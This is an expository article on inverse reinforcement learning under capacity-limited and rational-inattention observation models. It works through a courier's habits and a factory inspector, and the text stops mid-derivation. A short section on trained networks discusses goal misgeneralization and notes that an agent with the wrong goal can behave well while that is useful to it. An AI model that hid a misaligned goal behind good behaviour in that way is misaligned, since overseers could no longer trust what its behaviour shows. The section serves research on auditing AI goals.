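# Inferring rewards from agents with limited information capacity

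## Reading rewards from imperfect choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a numerical score, and searches for behavior that earns a high total. The inverse problem starts from behavior, such as a driver's record of turns or a mouse's path through a maze, and looks for a reward that would explain it. Economists do something similar, called revealed preference, when they infer tastes from purchases. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to study animals, to train robots from demonstrations, and to find out what people want. The last use is harder because the inferred reward has to match the person's actual preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot that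 only imitates a driver can use a reward the driver never had, as long as it drives well.

Real agents make mistakes. A mistake is a choice that earns less reward than another choice would have, so an observer who does not yet know the reward cannot tell which choices were mistakes just by looking. The observer has to assume something about how the agent errs. The agent might choose with some random noise, plan well but only a few steps ahead, or take in too little about its situation and fall back on what it usually does.

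### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually set the problem in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent acting over time. At each step the agent is in a state *s*, which includes everything about the present that affects what happens next. It takes an action *a*, receives a reward U(s,a), and moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In tasks with many steps, the agent cares about the total reward, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. The value Q(s,a) is the total the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and acts as well as possible afterward. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest value.

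As a small example, a courier crosses a river every working day by either a bridge or a tunnel. The bridge is faster on clear days, and the tunnel is faster when traffic jams the bridge. The state is the condition of the bridge, and the actions are the two crossings. Her reward is 1 for the faster crossing and 0 for the slower one. Each decision problem ends after one step, so the value of an action equals its reward.

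### The observation model

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, separate two kinds of model. A forward model predicts behavior from beliefs and goals, and an inverse model infers beliefs and goals from behavior, often with a forward model as an ingredient. Bayes' rule makes the connection:

P(U | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | U) × P(U)

The last factor, the prior, is how plausible the observer found the reward function U before watching anything. The middle factor, the likelihood, is the probability that an agent with reward U would behave as observed. The observation model, which Skalse and Abate call the "behavioural model", is the rule that gives this probability for every possible reward. The data affect the observer's beliefs about the reward only through this model.

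Even a perfect observation model would leave some doubt about the reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal and so fits any behavior. A wrong observation model adds more doubt. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, stress that many pairs of a reward and a planning process generate the same behavior, so inferring the reward requires assumptions about planning. The usual assumptions are crude. Skalse and Abate remark that a full account of how human preferences produce behavior would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science, whereas most algorithms assume some simple form of noisy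 optimality.

### Random noise and short horizons

The simplest observation model has the agent act optimally. It breaks at the first slip, because a single suboptimal action has probability zero under the true reward and Bayes' rule then discards that reward for good. Most researchers therefore soften it. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions *b* and makes the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, in the same units as the reward. If one action's value exceeds another's by T, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. At a very high temperature the agent chooses at random, and as T approaches zero it becomes a perfect maximizer. Many papers write the formula with β = 1/T and treat β as the agent's degree of rationality. In a close variant, causal entropy maximization,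 the agent receives a bonus for random choices, which gives the same exponential form with slightly different values.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects arguments for the model beyond its convenience. The formula satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is on offer. One can also derive it from an agent that must spend energy to find out which option is best. The paper also notes that this is only one plausible model of noisy choice. Economists and marketing researchers often assume instead that people maximize a utility perturbed by random shocks.

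The Boltzmann model assumes that the agent's choices follow the true value of every action in every state, with noise entering only when it acts. Mistakes that lose little value are therefore more common than those that lose a lot, whatever their cause. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning or exploration. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that the probability of an action depends only on its true value, not on how hard that value is to work out.

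Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with a maze containing two stars. When both stars are easy to reach, the agent goes to the orange one. In a second maze, the best route to the orange star isn't any longer, but it is harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. An observer who assumes the agent plans fully would have to conclude that its preference changed between mazes. They show a set of three such paths that cannot all be optimal under any single reward function, but that an agent with limited lookahead easily produces.

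The fixed-depth model places the error in the planning. The agent considers sequences of actions up to a set number of steps, adds up the reward along each, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from where it lands. It makes no errors within its horizon. Some versions, including Kim and colleagues', add a learned estimate for what lies beyond the horizon. A cutoff differs from ordinary discounting, which shrinks distant rewards gradually and never drops them. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) contrasts earlier work, which modeled agents as noisy actors as the Boltzmann model does, with the alternative of modeling them as planners with limited resources.

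### A habit mistaken for a preference

Now suppose the observer has forty days of the courier's crossings.

| | Bridge | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 28 clear days | 27 | 1 |
| 12 jammed days | 9 | 3 |
| All 40 days | 36 | 4 |

An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model can calculate differences in reward from the table, since the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in reward divided by T. On clear days the odds are 27 to 1 for the bridge, so the observer infers that the courier prefers the bridge by ln 27, or 3.3 units of T. On jammed days the odds are 3 to 1, so the observer infers that she prefers the bridge by 1.1 units. The observer concludes that she would rather sit in traffic on the bridge than drive through an open tunnel, and a navigation system built on that conclusion would send her into the jam.

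The fixed-depth model doesn't help here, because the decision is only one step long and a planner who looks one step ahead already sees everything. Under this model, the observer has to conclude from her nine crossings on a jammed bridge that she likes it there, and can't explain the three days she took the tunnel without also adding noise.

Suppose instead that on most mornings the courier does not check the traffic. She habitually takes the bridge, at odds of 9 to 1 over the whole period. When the bridge was jammed, those odds fell to a third of their usual level, and on clear days they rose to three times that level. An observer who allows for the habit correctly infers that she prefers the tunnel when the bridge is jammed, which is the opposite of the preference inferred earlier from the same data.

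The Boltzmann observer can get the sign right by assuming in advance that the reward depends only on speed and not on any liking for the bridge itself. But she took the faster route on 30 days out of 40, so the fitted model gives that route a probability of three quarters in both states. It therefore predicts nine tunnel crossings on the jammed days, when she made three. The inferred reward is correct because the prior happened to be right, but the model describes her behavior poorly.

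Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, warn that if a systematic bias keeps an agent from choosing the option it prefers, an observer who treats the bias as random error may conclude that the agent does not prefer that option. Their example is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values, so predictive accuracy alone does not show that an inferred reward is correct.

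### Measuring how much a choice depends on the situation

The courier's problem is that her decision depends only slightly on the state of the bridge. Information theory gives a way to measure that dependence. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) is a short introduction to the three quantities involved.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a distribution p it is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

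Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and one bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss. The bridge is clear on 70% of days and jammed on 30%, so its state has an entropy of 0.61 nats (0.88 bits).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

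KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

Chodrow explains the divergence as the average surprise per observation for someone who expects q when the truth is p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not a true distance, because swapping p and q generally changes the answer. On jammed days the courier takes the bridge 75% of the time and the tunnel 25%, compared with 90% and 10% overall. The divergence is 0.75 ln(0.75/0.9) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1), or 0.092 nats (0.13 bits). On clear days, when she behaves almost as usual, it is 0.030 nats (0.04 bits).

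Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. One definition is the drop in uncertainty about the action that comes from learning the state. An equivalent one, more useful here, is the average over states of the KL divergence between what the agent does in that state and what it does overall:

I(S;A) = Σ p(s) KL(π(·|s)‖p(·))

Here p(·) stands for the agent's overall action frequencies. This mutual information between states and actions is called the policy complexity. For the courier it is 0.7 × 0.030 + 0.3 × 0.092, or 0.049 nats (0.07 bits). It would have been 0.61 nats if she had checked the traffic every morning and always taken the faster route, and zero if she had always taken the bridge. Her choices therefore carry about 8% of the available information. By the data processing inequality, processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so a bottleneck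 anywhere between an agent's senses and its actions also limits its policy complexity.

The capacity-limited model builds on this quantity. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this family of models, which treat the policy as a communication channel from states to actions that can carry only a limited number of bits. In the form used here, the agent maximizes its reward minus a penalty of λ for each unit of information that its actions carry about the state. Its default is the action distribution it uses when its actions carry no information about the state. The courier's default is to take the bridge most of the time.

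### Aims and errors in trained networks

The three observation models compared here, Boltzmann, fixed-depth and capacity-limited, each began as a description of people or animals, but the choice among them has become pressing for artificial neural networks. Developers write down a training objective, but training produces numerical weights, and no single weight specifies a goal. An observer has to infer the network's goal from its behavior, which includes mistakes.

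The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The report presents this as an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal from its training. Another possible reading is that the agent's reward does depend on getting the coin, but its actions take almost no account of where the coin is, because that information was never useful during training.

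Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to language model agents. They note that an agent that consistently fails may have the goal but lack the capability to achieve it. They also warn that an agent with the wrong goal can behave well for as long as good behavior is useful to it. Inverse reinforcement learning is one candidate method, though *IR³* (2026) notes that it has seen little use so far for auditing language models after they have been trained on human feedback.

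In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a model's error, when it does something its developers did not intend, is bias, which they take as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and how much is variance, or inconsistency. A capacity limit would complicate that division. The courier has the goal she should have, yet she errs in the same direction nearly every time the bridge jams.

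If the coin agent's reward really is for reaching the coin, the three models predict different errors. A Boltzmann agent would err most often where two moves had nearly equal value, with no pull toward the old location. A fixed-depth agent would go straight to any coin within its planning range and lose its way only when the coin was farther away. A capacity-limited agent whose default came from training would drift to the old location even with the coin close by. The agent's actual behavior fits the capacity-limited model, but it fits equally well an agent whose reward is for reaching the old location.

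## How a limit on information produces default-biased behavior

An agent with the right goal would walk to the coin's old location only if responding to the new location carried a penalty. The capacity-limited model includes such a penalty, and a short calculation shows how it shifts behavior toward a default.

For example, an automated inspector on a production line checks parts one at a time, and 80% of them are sound and 20% are cracked. It earns a reward of 1 for passing a sound part or rejecting a cracked one, and 0 for a mistake. Its objective subtracts λ = 0.455 from the expected reward for each nat of information it uses. This value makes exp(1/λ) about 9, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

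### One decision with a given default

Suppose the inspector begins each decision with a default, a probability d(a) for each action *a*. Looking at the part lets it shift these probabilities, and it pays λ for every nat of KL divergence between the probabilities it ends with and the default. In state *s* it chooses the policy that maximizes

Σ_a π(a|s) U(s,a) − λ KL(π(·|s)‖d)

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for departing from the default. The penalty is zero for an agent that keeps to its default, and λ ln 100, or about 4.6λ, for one that always chooses an action with a default probability of 1 in 100. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) derived this objective from axioms about resource costs, drawing on an analogy with thermodynamics. Later papers call the objective the free energy.

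To find the best policy, consider this candidate:

π*(a|s) = d(a) exp(U(s,a)/λ) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ_b d(b) exp(U(s,b)/λ)

Z(s) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(s,a) = λ ln(π*(a|s)/d(a)) + λ ln Z(s). Substituting this for U(s,a) in the objective turns it into

λ ln Z(s) − λ KL(π(·|s)‖π*(·|s))

The agent's choice of policy affects only the second term, which is zero for π* and lowers the objective for any other policy. The most the agent can get from the decision, net of the information penalty, is λ ln Z(s).

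The bias is easiest to see in the odds between two actions:

ln [π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = ln [d(a)/d(b)] + [U(s,a) − U(s,b)]/λ

The default contributes the same amount in every state, and the reward adds to or subtracts from it. The courier in the previous section fits this equation exactly, with exp(1/λ) equal to 3. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), a review of the economic literature, describes the default term as a bias that works like adding λ ln d(a) to the reward of action *a* in every state.

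As λ approaches zero, the reward term in the formula outweighs the default, and the agent takes the best action in every state, provided its default gives that action some probability. As λ grows without limit, the reward term vanishes and the agent follows its default whatever the state. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gets the same range of behavior by capping the divergence from the default at some number K, and λ then measures how much reward a slightly larger K would bring.

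If the default gives every action the same probability, it cancels out of the formula, leaving the Boltzmann model with temperature λ. A Boltzmann agent is therefore a capacity-limited agent whose default is fixed as uniform, and the two observation models differ only in what the agent does when it ignores the state.

### Where the default comes from

An agent that meets the same mix of states for long enough can choose its default too. Its information cost, averaged over states, splits into two parts:

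Σ_s p(s) KL(π(·|s)‖d) = I(S;A) + KL(p(·)‖d)

Here p(a) is the overall frequency of action *a*, as before. The split follows from writing ln(π/d) as ln(π/p) + ln(p/d) and averaging over states and actions. The default d affects only the last term, which is zero when d = p. With this adapted default, the average penalty is λ times the mutual information between states and actions, so the agent maximizes expected reward minus λ times its policy complexity.

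Economists derived this objective in a different way. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) models an agent that can study its situation before choosing. The agent can ask any questions, choose how noisy the answers are, and then take the action that looks best. It incurs a penalty proportional to how much the answers reduce its uncertainty. The paper proves that such an agent never arranges to receive two different answers that lead to the same action, because it would be penalized for a distinction it does not use. Its answers and actions therefore carry the same information, so an observer can calculate the penalty from states and actions without knowing the questions.

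The adapted default is circular, because the action frequencies depend on the policy and the policy depends on the action frequencies. Matějka and McKay resolve the circle with a condition that must hold for every action the agent ever takes:

Σ_s p(s) exp(U(s,a)/λ) / Z(s) = 1

For an action the agent never takes, the left side is at most 1. Maćkowiak and colleagues report that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for a solution.

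For the inspector, let *p* be the share of all parts that it passes. Then Z is 9p + (1 − p), or 1 + 8p, for a sound part and p + 9(1 − p), or 9 − 8p, for a cracked one. The condition for passing becomes

0.8 × 9/(1 + 8p) + 0.2 × 1/(9 − 8p) = 1

The solution is p = 0.875, which makes the two terms 0.9 and 0.1. The choice formula then gives a pass rate of 0.875 × 9/8, or 98.4%, for sound parts and 0.875 × 1/2, or 43.75%, for cracked ones.

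### What the inspector does

The table compares this inspector with three others that inspect the same parts. The last column subtracts 0.455 per nat of information from each inspector's average reward.

| Inspector | Passes sound parts | Passes cracked parts | Correct overall | Policy complexity (nats) | Reward minus information price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
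| Capacity-limited | 98.4% | 43.75% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Boltzmann, same λ | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Passes everything | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 | 0.80 |

The capacity-limited inspector and the Boltzmann inspector are right equally often, but they make different mistakes. The Boltzmann inspector misjudges one in ten sound parts and one in ten cracked parts, because both mistakes lose the same reward. The capacity-limited inspector's mistakes are mostly cracked parts that it passes. At this penalty on information, perfect inspection is the worst policy in the table, worse even than passing every part.

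The error rates also change predictably with the share of cracked parts. Of the parts that the capacity-limited inspector passes, 90% are sound, and of those it rejects, 90% are cracked. If the share of cracked parts rises to 30%, both figures stay at 90%, a property that Maćkowiak and colleagues call posterior invariance. To keep them there, the inspector has to reject more parts, so it passes 75% of the total and catches 75% of the cracked parts instead of 56%. A cracked part is therefore more likely to be passed when cracks are rare, even though the inspector is paid the same for catching it.

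If the share of cracked parts falls to 10%, the inspector stops looking, because passing everything is right 90% of the time without any information. The same thing happens at the original 20% if λ, the penalty per nat of information, rises enough. Write *k* for exp(1/λ). The inspector never rejects a part if 0.8/k + 0.2k is at most 1, which is true for any *k* from 1 to 4. At k = 4, λ is about 0.72, so the inspector passes every part once λ reaches that value. An agent with a fixed default instead responds to the state less and less as λ rises, and stops responding only in the limit as λ goes to infinity.

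A frozen default also affects how an agent behaves when its environment changes. Suppose half the parts start coming out cracked. An inspector whose default adapts will move to passing half the parts and will again be right 90% of the time on each kind. An inspector whose default stays at 87.5% will still pass 98.4% of sound parts and 43.75% of cracked ones, and its overall accuracy will drop to 77%. The two inspectors behaved identically in the old environment, so no amount of data from it could have distinguished them.

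With a penalty of λ on information, the inspector uses more information when correct decisions are paid more. Matějka and McKay note that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing λ by that constant. If the pay for a correct decision doubles to 2, *k* becomes 81, and the inspector catches 95% of cracked parts. Under a hard cap of 0.18 nats, the inspector would not improve, because it was already using all the information the cap allows. A penalty with the right λ gives the same behavior as a cap in any single problem, but the two predict different responses to a change in stakes.

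The inspector differs more clearly from the Boltzmann model when an option is duplicated. Suppose the factory installs a second, identical reject bin. The Boltzmann formula now divides probability among three actions, so the Boltzmann inspector passes only 9 sound parts in 11, or 82%, down from 90%, even though the parts and the pay are the same. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. Matějka and McKay show that the objection doesn't apply to their agent, because it ignores duplicates that it knows to be equivalent. The capacity-limited inspector splits its rejections between the two bins in some proportion and treats the parts exactly as before.

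They also show that adding an option can make an existing option more popular, which can't happen if choices come from fixed rewards plus random noise. The new option may make it worthwhile for the agent to study the situation, and the agent may then learn that an old option is better.

### Computing the policy

With more than a few states and actions, nobody solves the condition by hand. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto each published in 1972 for problems in communication. It alternates between two steps:

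1. Hold the default fixed and compute the policy from the exponential formula.
2. Hold the policy fixed and reset the default to that policy's average action frequencies.

Each step picks the best value of one quantity given the other, so the objective never falls. If the inspector starts from a uniform default, the first round gives the Boltzmann policy, which passes 74% of all parts. That pass rate becomes the new default. Further rounds give pass rates of 82%, 85%, 86% and 87%, and the gap to 87.5% shrinks by a little under half each time.

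The number of Blahut–Arimoto rounds can matter a great deal when the penalty on information, λ, is large. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) simulated an agent choosing among three actions. The agent's beliefs about their average rewards were normal distributions centered on −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The simulation ran a fixed number of rounds from a uniform start, with λ varied from 0.01 to 10,000. When λ was below about 0.1, the agent took each action about as often as it believed that action to be best. As λ rose through moderate values, it stopped taking the worst action, then the middle one, until it always took the best. When λ was above about 10, it drifted back toward choosing at random, much as a Boltzmann agent does when its temperature rises.

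That last stretch does not agree with the exact solution. Matějka and McKay prove that when λ is infinite, the agent always takes the action with the highest average reward, which requires no information. The algorithm probably stopped too early. When λ is very large, each round multiplies an action's default probability by roughly exp(Ū/λ), where Ū is the action's average reward. After *K* rounds from a uniform start, the probabilities are close to a Boltzmann distribution with temperature λ/K. At λ = 10, the inspector's exact policy is to pass every part, but after ten rounds the algorithm has it passing only about 64%. A researcher who stopped there and compared the result with the Boltzmann model would be comparing two nearly identical models.

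### Which quantity each tradition limits

Several fields arrived at nearly the same mathematics while limiting different things. In economics the idea is called rational inattention. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, let an agent's actions depend on its observations only through a channel of finite capacity, and found that this limit could explain sluggish prices much as the adjustment costs that economists add to their models do. Maćkowiak and colleagues credit him with the idea that people choose which information to take in, as well as how much. Matějka and McKay replaced Sims's hard cap with a penalty per unit of information and derived the choice probabilities for a finite list of actions.

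Ortega and Braun limit how far deliberation can move an agent from its default behavior. The default is specified as part of the problem and need not match the agent's average behavior. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that this generalizes the Boltzmann rules of psychology and economics by allowing any prior distribution over actions. This model suits an agent whose habits come from other settings.

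Psychologists and neuroscientists use the adapted default in a framework that Lai and Gershman call policy compression. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* describes the policy as an encoder that compresses the state into a codeword, followed by a decoder that turns the codeword into an action, partly at random. Each level of policy complexity has a highest attainable average reward, and these maxima form a frontier that no agent can exceed. The capacity-limited inspector is on the frontier, with 0.18 nats and 90% accuracy. The Boltzmann inspector is below it, because 0.25 nats would be enough for 93% accuracy. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, which reports experiments on people, the limit is a cap on complexity, and the solution is the same exponential formula.

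*Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* explains why the limit should be on mutual information. By Shannon's coding theorem, mutual information is the minimum average number of bits needed to send the right action through a noisy channel without error. An agent that has fewer bits available must make its actions depend less on the state.

Arumugam and colleagues place the limit on information between an agent's beliefs about its environment and its actions. The "state" in their formula is a guess about how the environment works, sampled from the agent's beliefs. An agent with a tight limit can therefore know a great deal about its environment but use little of that knowledge when choosing actions.

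Information costs other than mutual information are possible, but the choice of cost matters less when the observer has data from only one environment. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for any fixed mix of states, an inattentive agent with a suitable information cost can reproduce the choice probabilities of any model that adds random noise to fixed rewards. A good fit in a single environment is therefore weak evidence that inattention caused the errors. To distinguish inattention from random noise, the observer needs data in which the mix of states, the payoffs or the list of options changes.

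### Decisions that affect later states

Most agents act many times, and their actions influence what they face next. With a frozen default the extension is straightforward. The value of an action now includes the future, net of future information costs:

Q(s,a) = U(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = λ ln Σ_a d(a) exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy has the same formula as before, with Q in place of U. Ortega and colleagues derive this recursion for decision trees and solve it backward from the final step.

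Because V includes a penalty for information, an agent will act to avoid situations that demand attention. A sound part is worth λ ln 8, or 0.95, to the inspector, and a cracked one only λ ln 2, or 0.32, although a correct decision earns the same reward for both. If the inspector could choose between production lines while its default stayed fixed, it would prefer the line with fewer cracked parts. An observer who overlooked the information penalty might conclude that the inspector disliked cracked parts.

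*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) compares several such objectives. One rewards a planner for the entropy of its policy, and another penalizes it for diverging from a reference policy. The paper's own version also covers agents that cannot see the state directly and have to form beliefs about it. It separately penalizes the complexity of the agent's decisions, of its assumptions about how the environment works, and of how it turns observations into beliefs, so an agent can lower its penalty by simplifying any of the three.

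An adapted default makes the sequential problem harder, because the agent's average action frequencies depend on how often it visits each state, which in turn depends on its policy. Suppose that one part in ten normally comes out cracked, but passing a cracked part damages the machine, so that the next part is cracked half the time. If the inspector passes everything, 16.7% of parts are cracked in the long run. At that rate, looking is worthwhile even for an inspector that considers only the current part, and it catches 45% of the cracked ones. The share of cracked parts then falls to 12.8%. Because cracks are rarer, the inspector's default shifts further toward passing, and it catches only 25%, which raises the share to 14.3%. The share keeps rising and falling by smaller amounts until it settles at 13.8%, with the inspector catching 31% of cracked parts. An inspector that also considered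 later parts would have a further reason to look now, which would change the frequencies again.

*On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* traces how researchers have handled this. Polani kept the distribution of states fixed, which removes the feedback. Still and Precup, and later Gershman and Lai, used the distribution that the policy itself produces. Tishby and Polani assumed that the agent has a complete model of its environment and split the objective into a separate piece for each state. All of them solve some variant of the alternating computation. But the theory behind that computation assumes that the distribution of states and the value of each action in each state are fixed. In sequential problems both change with the policy, so the guarantees for the one-step case do not simply carry over.

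The same survey describes another line of work, by Arumugam and Van Roy, in which the scarce resource is what an agent learns. An agent that does not know its environment could try to learn everything about it, but that may take more information than it can ever gather. It aims instead for a simplified version of the environment, called a learning target. The target is the version that carries the least information about the real environment while keeping the error in the values of actions below some tolerance *D*. Arumugam and Van Roy bound the total reward that such an agent loses over *K* episodes, compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start:

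expected loss ≤ √(Γ K R(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D

R(D) is the information in the target, *H* is the number of steps in an episode, and Γ is a constant that reflects how efficiently the agent explores. Raising the tolerance shrinks the first term, because the agent has less to learn, but enlarges the second, which grows in proportion to the number of episodes because the agent repeats its approximation errors in every one. This model explains why an agent might never learn some facts about its environment. Policy compression is more relevant to whether the coin agent wants the coin, because it explains why an agent might fail to act on a fact it has already learned.

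### Bits are not computation

The most serious objection to the model is that information and effort are different things. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, however much work it takes to reach. Suppose the inspector had to reject parts with prime serial numbers, and 20% of the parts had them. The frequencies and rewards would match those of the cracked parts, so the model would predict the same error rates with the same limit on information, even if the serial numbers were hundreds of digits long. Easy tasks can also transmit a lot of information. Copying a 20-digit serial number onto a form transmits up to 46 nats, but is very easy for a machine.

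The model can still fit the behavior if λ is higher for prime numbers than for cracks. But λ then has to be estimated separately for each task, so the model no longer predicts behavior on a new task and λ no longer describes a limit of the agent.

Matějka and McKay partly defend this information cost. They argue that if an agent learns about its situation by asking yes-or-no questions that each cost the same, the information cost is proportional to the expected number of questions. This describes a person gathering facts fairly well, but it does not cover reasoning from facts they already have.

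Ortega and colleagues answer the objection more directly by treating deliberation as search. An agent draws candidates at random from its default until it finds an acceptable one. If each draw succeeds with probability *q*, the expected number of draws is 1/q. They require that the penalty for a search depend only on *q*, vary smoothly with it, fall as success becomes more likely, and add up when one search follows another. Only a multiple of −ln q meets these requirements, so the penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws. The free energy objective follows from this penalty.

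The agent can carry out this search by drawing an action from its default and accepting it with probability exp((U(s,a) − U*)/λ), where U* is the highest reward available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. Ortega and colleagues prove that the accepted actions follow the capacity-limited formula exactly. For the inspector, U* is 1, so it always accepts a correct action and accepts a wrong one with probability 1/9. When the part is sound, its first draw is usually "pass", which is correct, and it needs 1.125 draws on average. When the part is cracked, it still usually draws "pass" but rejects most of those draws, so it needs 4.5 draws on average. This process reproduces the earlier pass rates of 98.4% for sound parts and 43.75% for cracked ones. The default bias arises because the inspector seldom draws the correct action for a cracked part.

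Draws and information match less closely than this suggests. For the cracked part, the logarithm of the expected number of draws is 1.50, but the KL divergence from the default is only 0.54 nats. The other 0.96 is the expected loss of reward from accepting wrong actions, divided by λ. Ortega and colleagues' derivation contains both terms. The expected number of draws grows exponentially with their sum, while the model penalizes only the KL divergence. Ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a thousand equally likely possibilities, whereas blind draws would take about a thousand tries to hit a particular one. A fixed penalty per draw is therefore not equivalent to a fixed penalty per nat.

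Search explains one kind of difficulty reasonably well, that of finding a decent move in a vast, unsorted set of possibilities. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among a million options, with a uniform default and rewards between 0 and 1. The number of options the agent had to inspect rose roughly in proportion to 1/λ, while the gains in reward tapered off. This number depended on the share of options that were good, not on the total, so adding another million options with the same mix of quality would not have changed it.

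But the simulation assumes that the agent can find out the reward of any option in a fixed number of steps. In the prime-number task, the inspector can draw both options almost immediately. All of the effort goes into finding out which one is correct, a step the search model treats as taking constant time. Blind search also overstates the effort when a problem has structure to exploit, as when a clerk looks up a name in an alphabetical list. Ortega and colleagues concede that the exact relationship between information constraints and the usual measures of computing resources, such as time and memory, "is not known". *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) treats the information-theoretic version as a special case of optimizing under a cost, so other cost functions could be used where this one fits badly.

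A related worry is that weighing rewards against information is often a harder calculation than the original problem, so an agent too limited to find the best action would seem even less able to find the best compromise. Ortega and colleagues reply that the agent never has to calculate the compromise. It tries to maximize its reward, runs out of resources at a moment it cannot foresee, and acts on what it has so far. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) makes the same point about an interrupted planner, which appears to an outside observer to optimize the free energy.

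To infer rewards, the observation model only has to get the probabilities of actions right. It does not have to describe the process that produced them. But the observer cannot safely assume that λ stays the same from one task to the next. An estimate of λ from parts with visible cracks could be badly off for parts whose cracks show up only after an hour of X-ray analysis, even though the inspector chooses between passing and rejecting the part in both tasks.

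## What can be recovered in theory

An observer who accepts the capacity-limited model can run its choice formula backward. Solved for the rewards, the formula becomes

U(s,a) − U(s,b) = λ [ln(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) − ln(d(a)/d(b))]

The observer gets the first logarithm by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. The second logarithm corrects for the agent's default. If the default is uniform, the correction is zero and the estimate is the same as the Boltzmann model's.

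The correction is large for the inspector, whose λ is 0.455. It passes 98.4% of sound parts, at odds of 63 to 1, and 43.75% of cracked ones, at odds of 7 to 9. Suppose a Boltzmann observer knows that the temperature is 0.455. The observer multiplies 0.455 by the logarithm of the odds and concludes that passing is worth 1.89 more than rejecting when the part is sound and 0.11 less when it is cracked. The true differences are +1 and −1. Both estimates are too high by 0.89, so the observer wrongly infers that the inspector has a general preference for passing parts, almost as strong as its preference for being right, and that it hardly minds passing a cracked part.

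The inspector passes 87.5% of all parts, which is odds of 7 to 1, and 0.455 × ln 7 is 0.89. Subtracting 0.89 from both estimates recovers +1 and −1.

### Habit or liking

The correction requires the default, and an observer may have no record of how a frozen default came about. Without it, the observer cannot tell a habit from a liking. To see why, pick any numbers g(a), one for each action and the same in every state. Imagine a second agent whose reward is U(s,a) + λg(a) and whose default is proportional to d(a) exp(−g(a)). Its choice probabilities are proportional to

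d(a) exp(−g(a)) × exp(U(s,a)/λ + g(a)) = d(a) exp(U(s,a)/λ)

The g terms cancel, so the two agents behave identically in every state. A longer record doesn't help tell them apart. Changing how often each state occurs doesn't help either, because neither the reward nor a frozen default depends on those frequencies.

If g is ln 7 for passing and 0 for rejecting, the second agent has a uniform default and a liking of 0.89 for passing. This is the agent the Boltzmann observer inferred. The observer's arithmetic was correct, and the agent it inferred could exist and would behave exactly like the inspector.

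The observer can still recover part of the reward. The assumed default shifts the estimated advantage of passing over rejecting by the same amount in every state, so it cancels when the observer compares states. That advantage is 2 higher for a sound part than for a cracked one, and every observer gets this difference right whatever default they assume. But they can't tell whether the inspector prefers rejecting a cracked part to passing it.

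An adapted default removes the confusion because it equals the agent's overall action frequencies, which the observer can count. By Bayes' rule, π(a|s)/p(a) equals p(s|a)/p(s), so the inverse formula simplifies to

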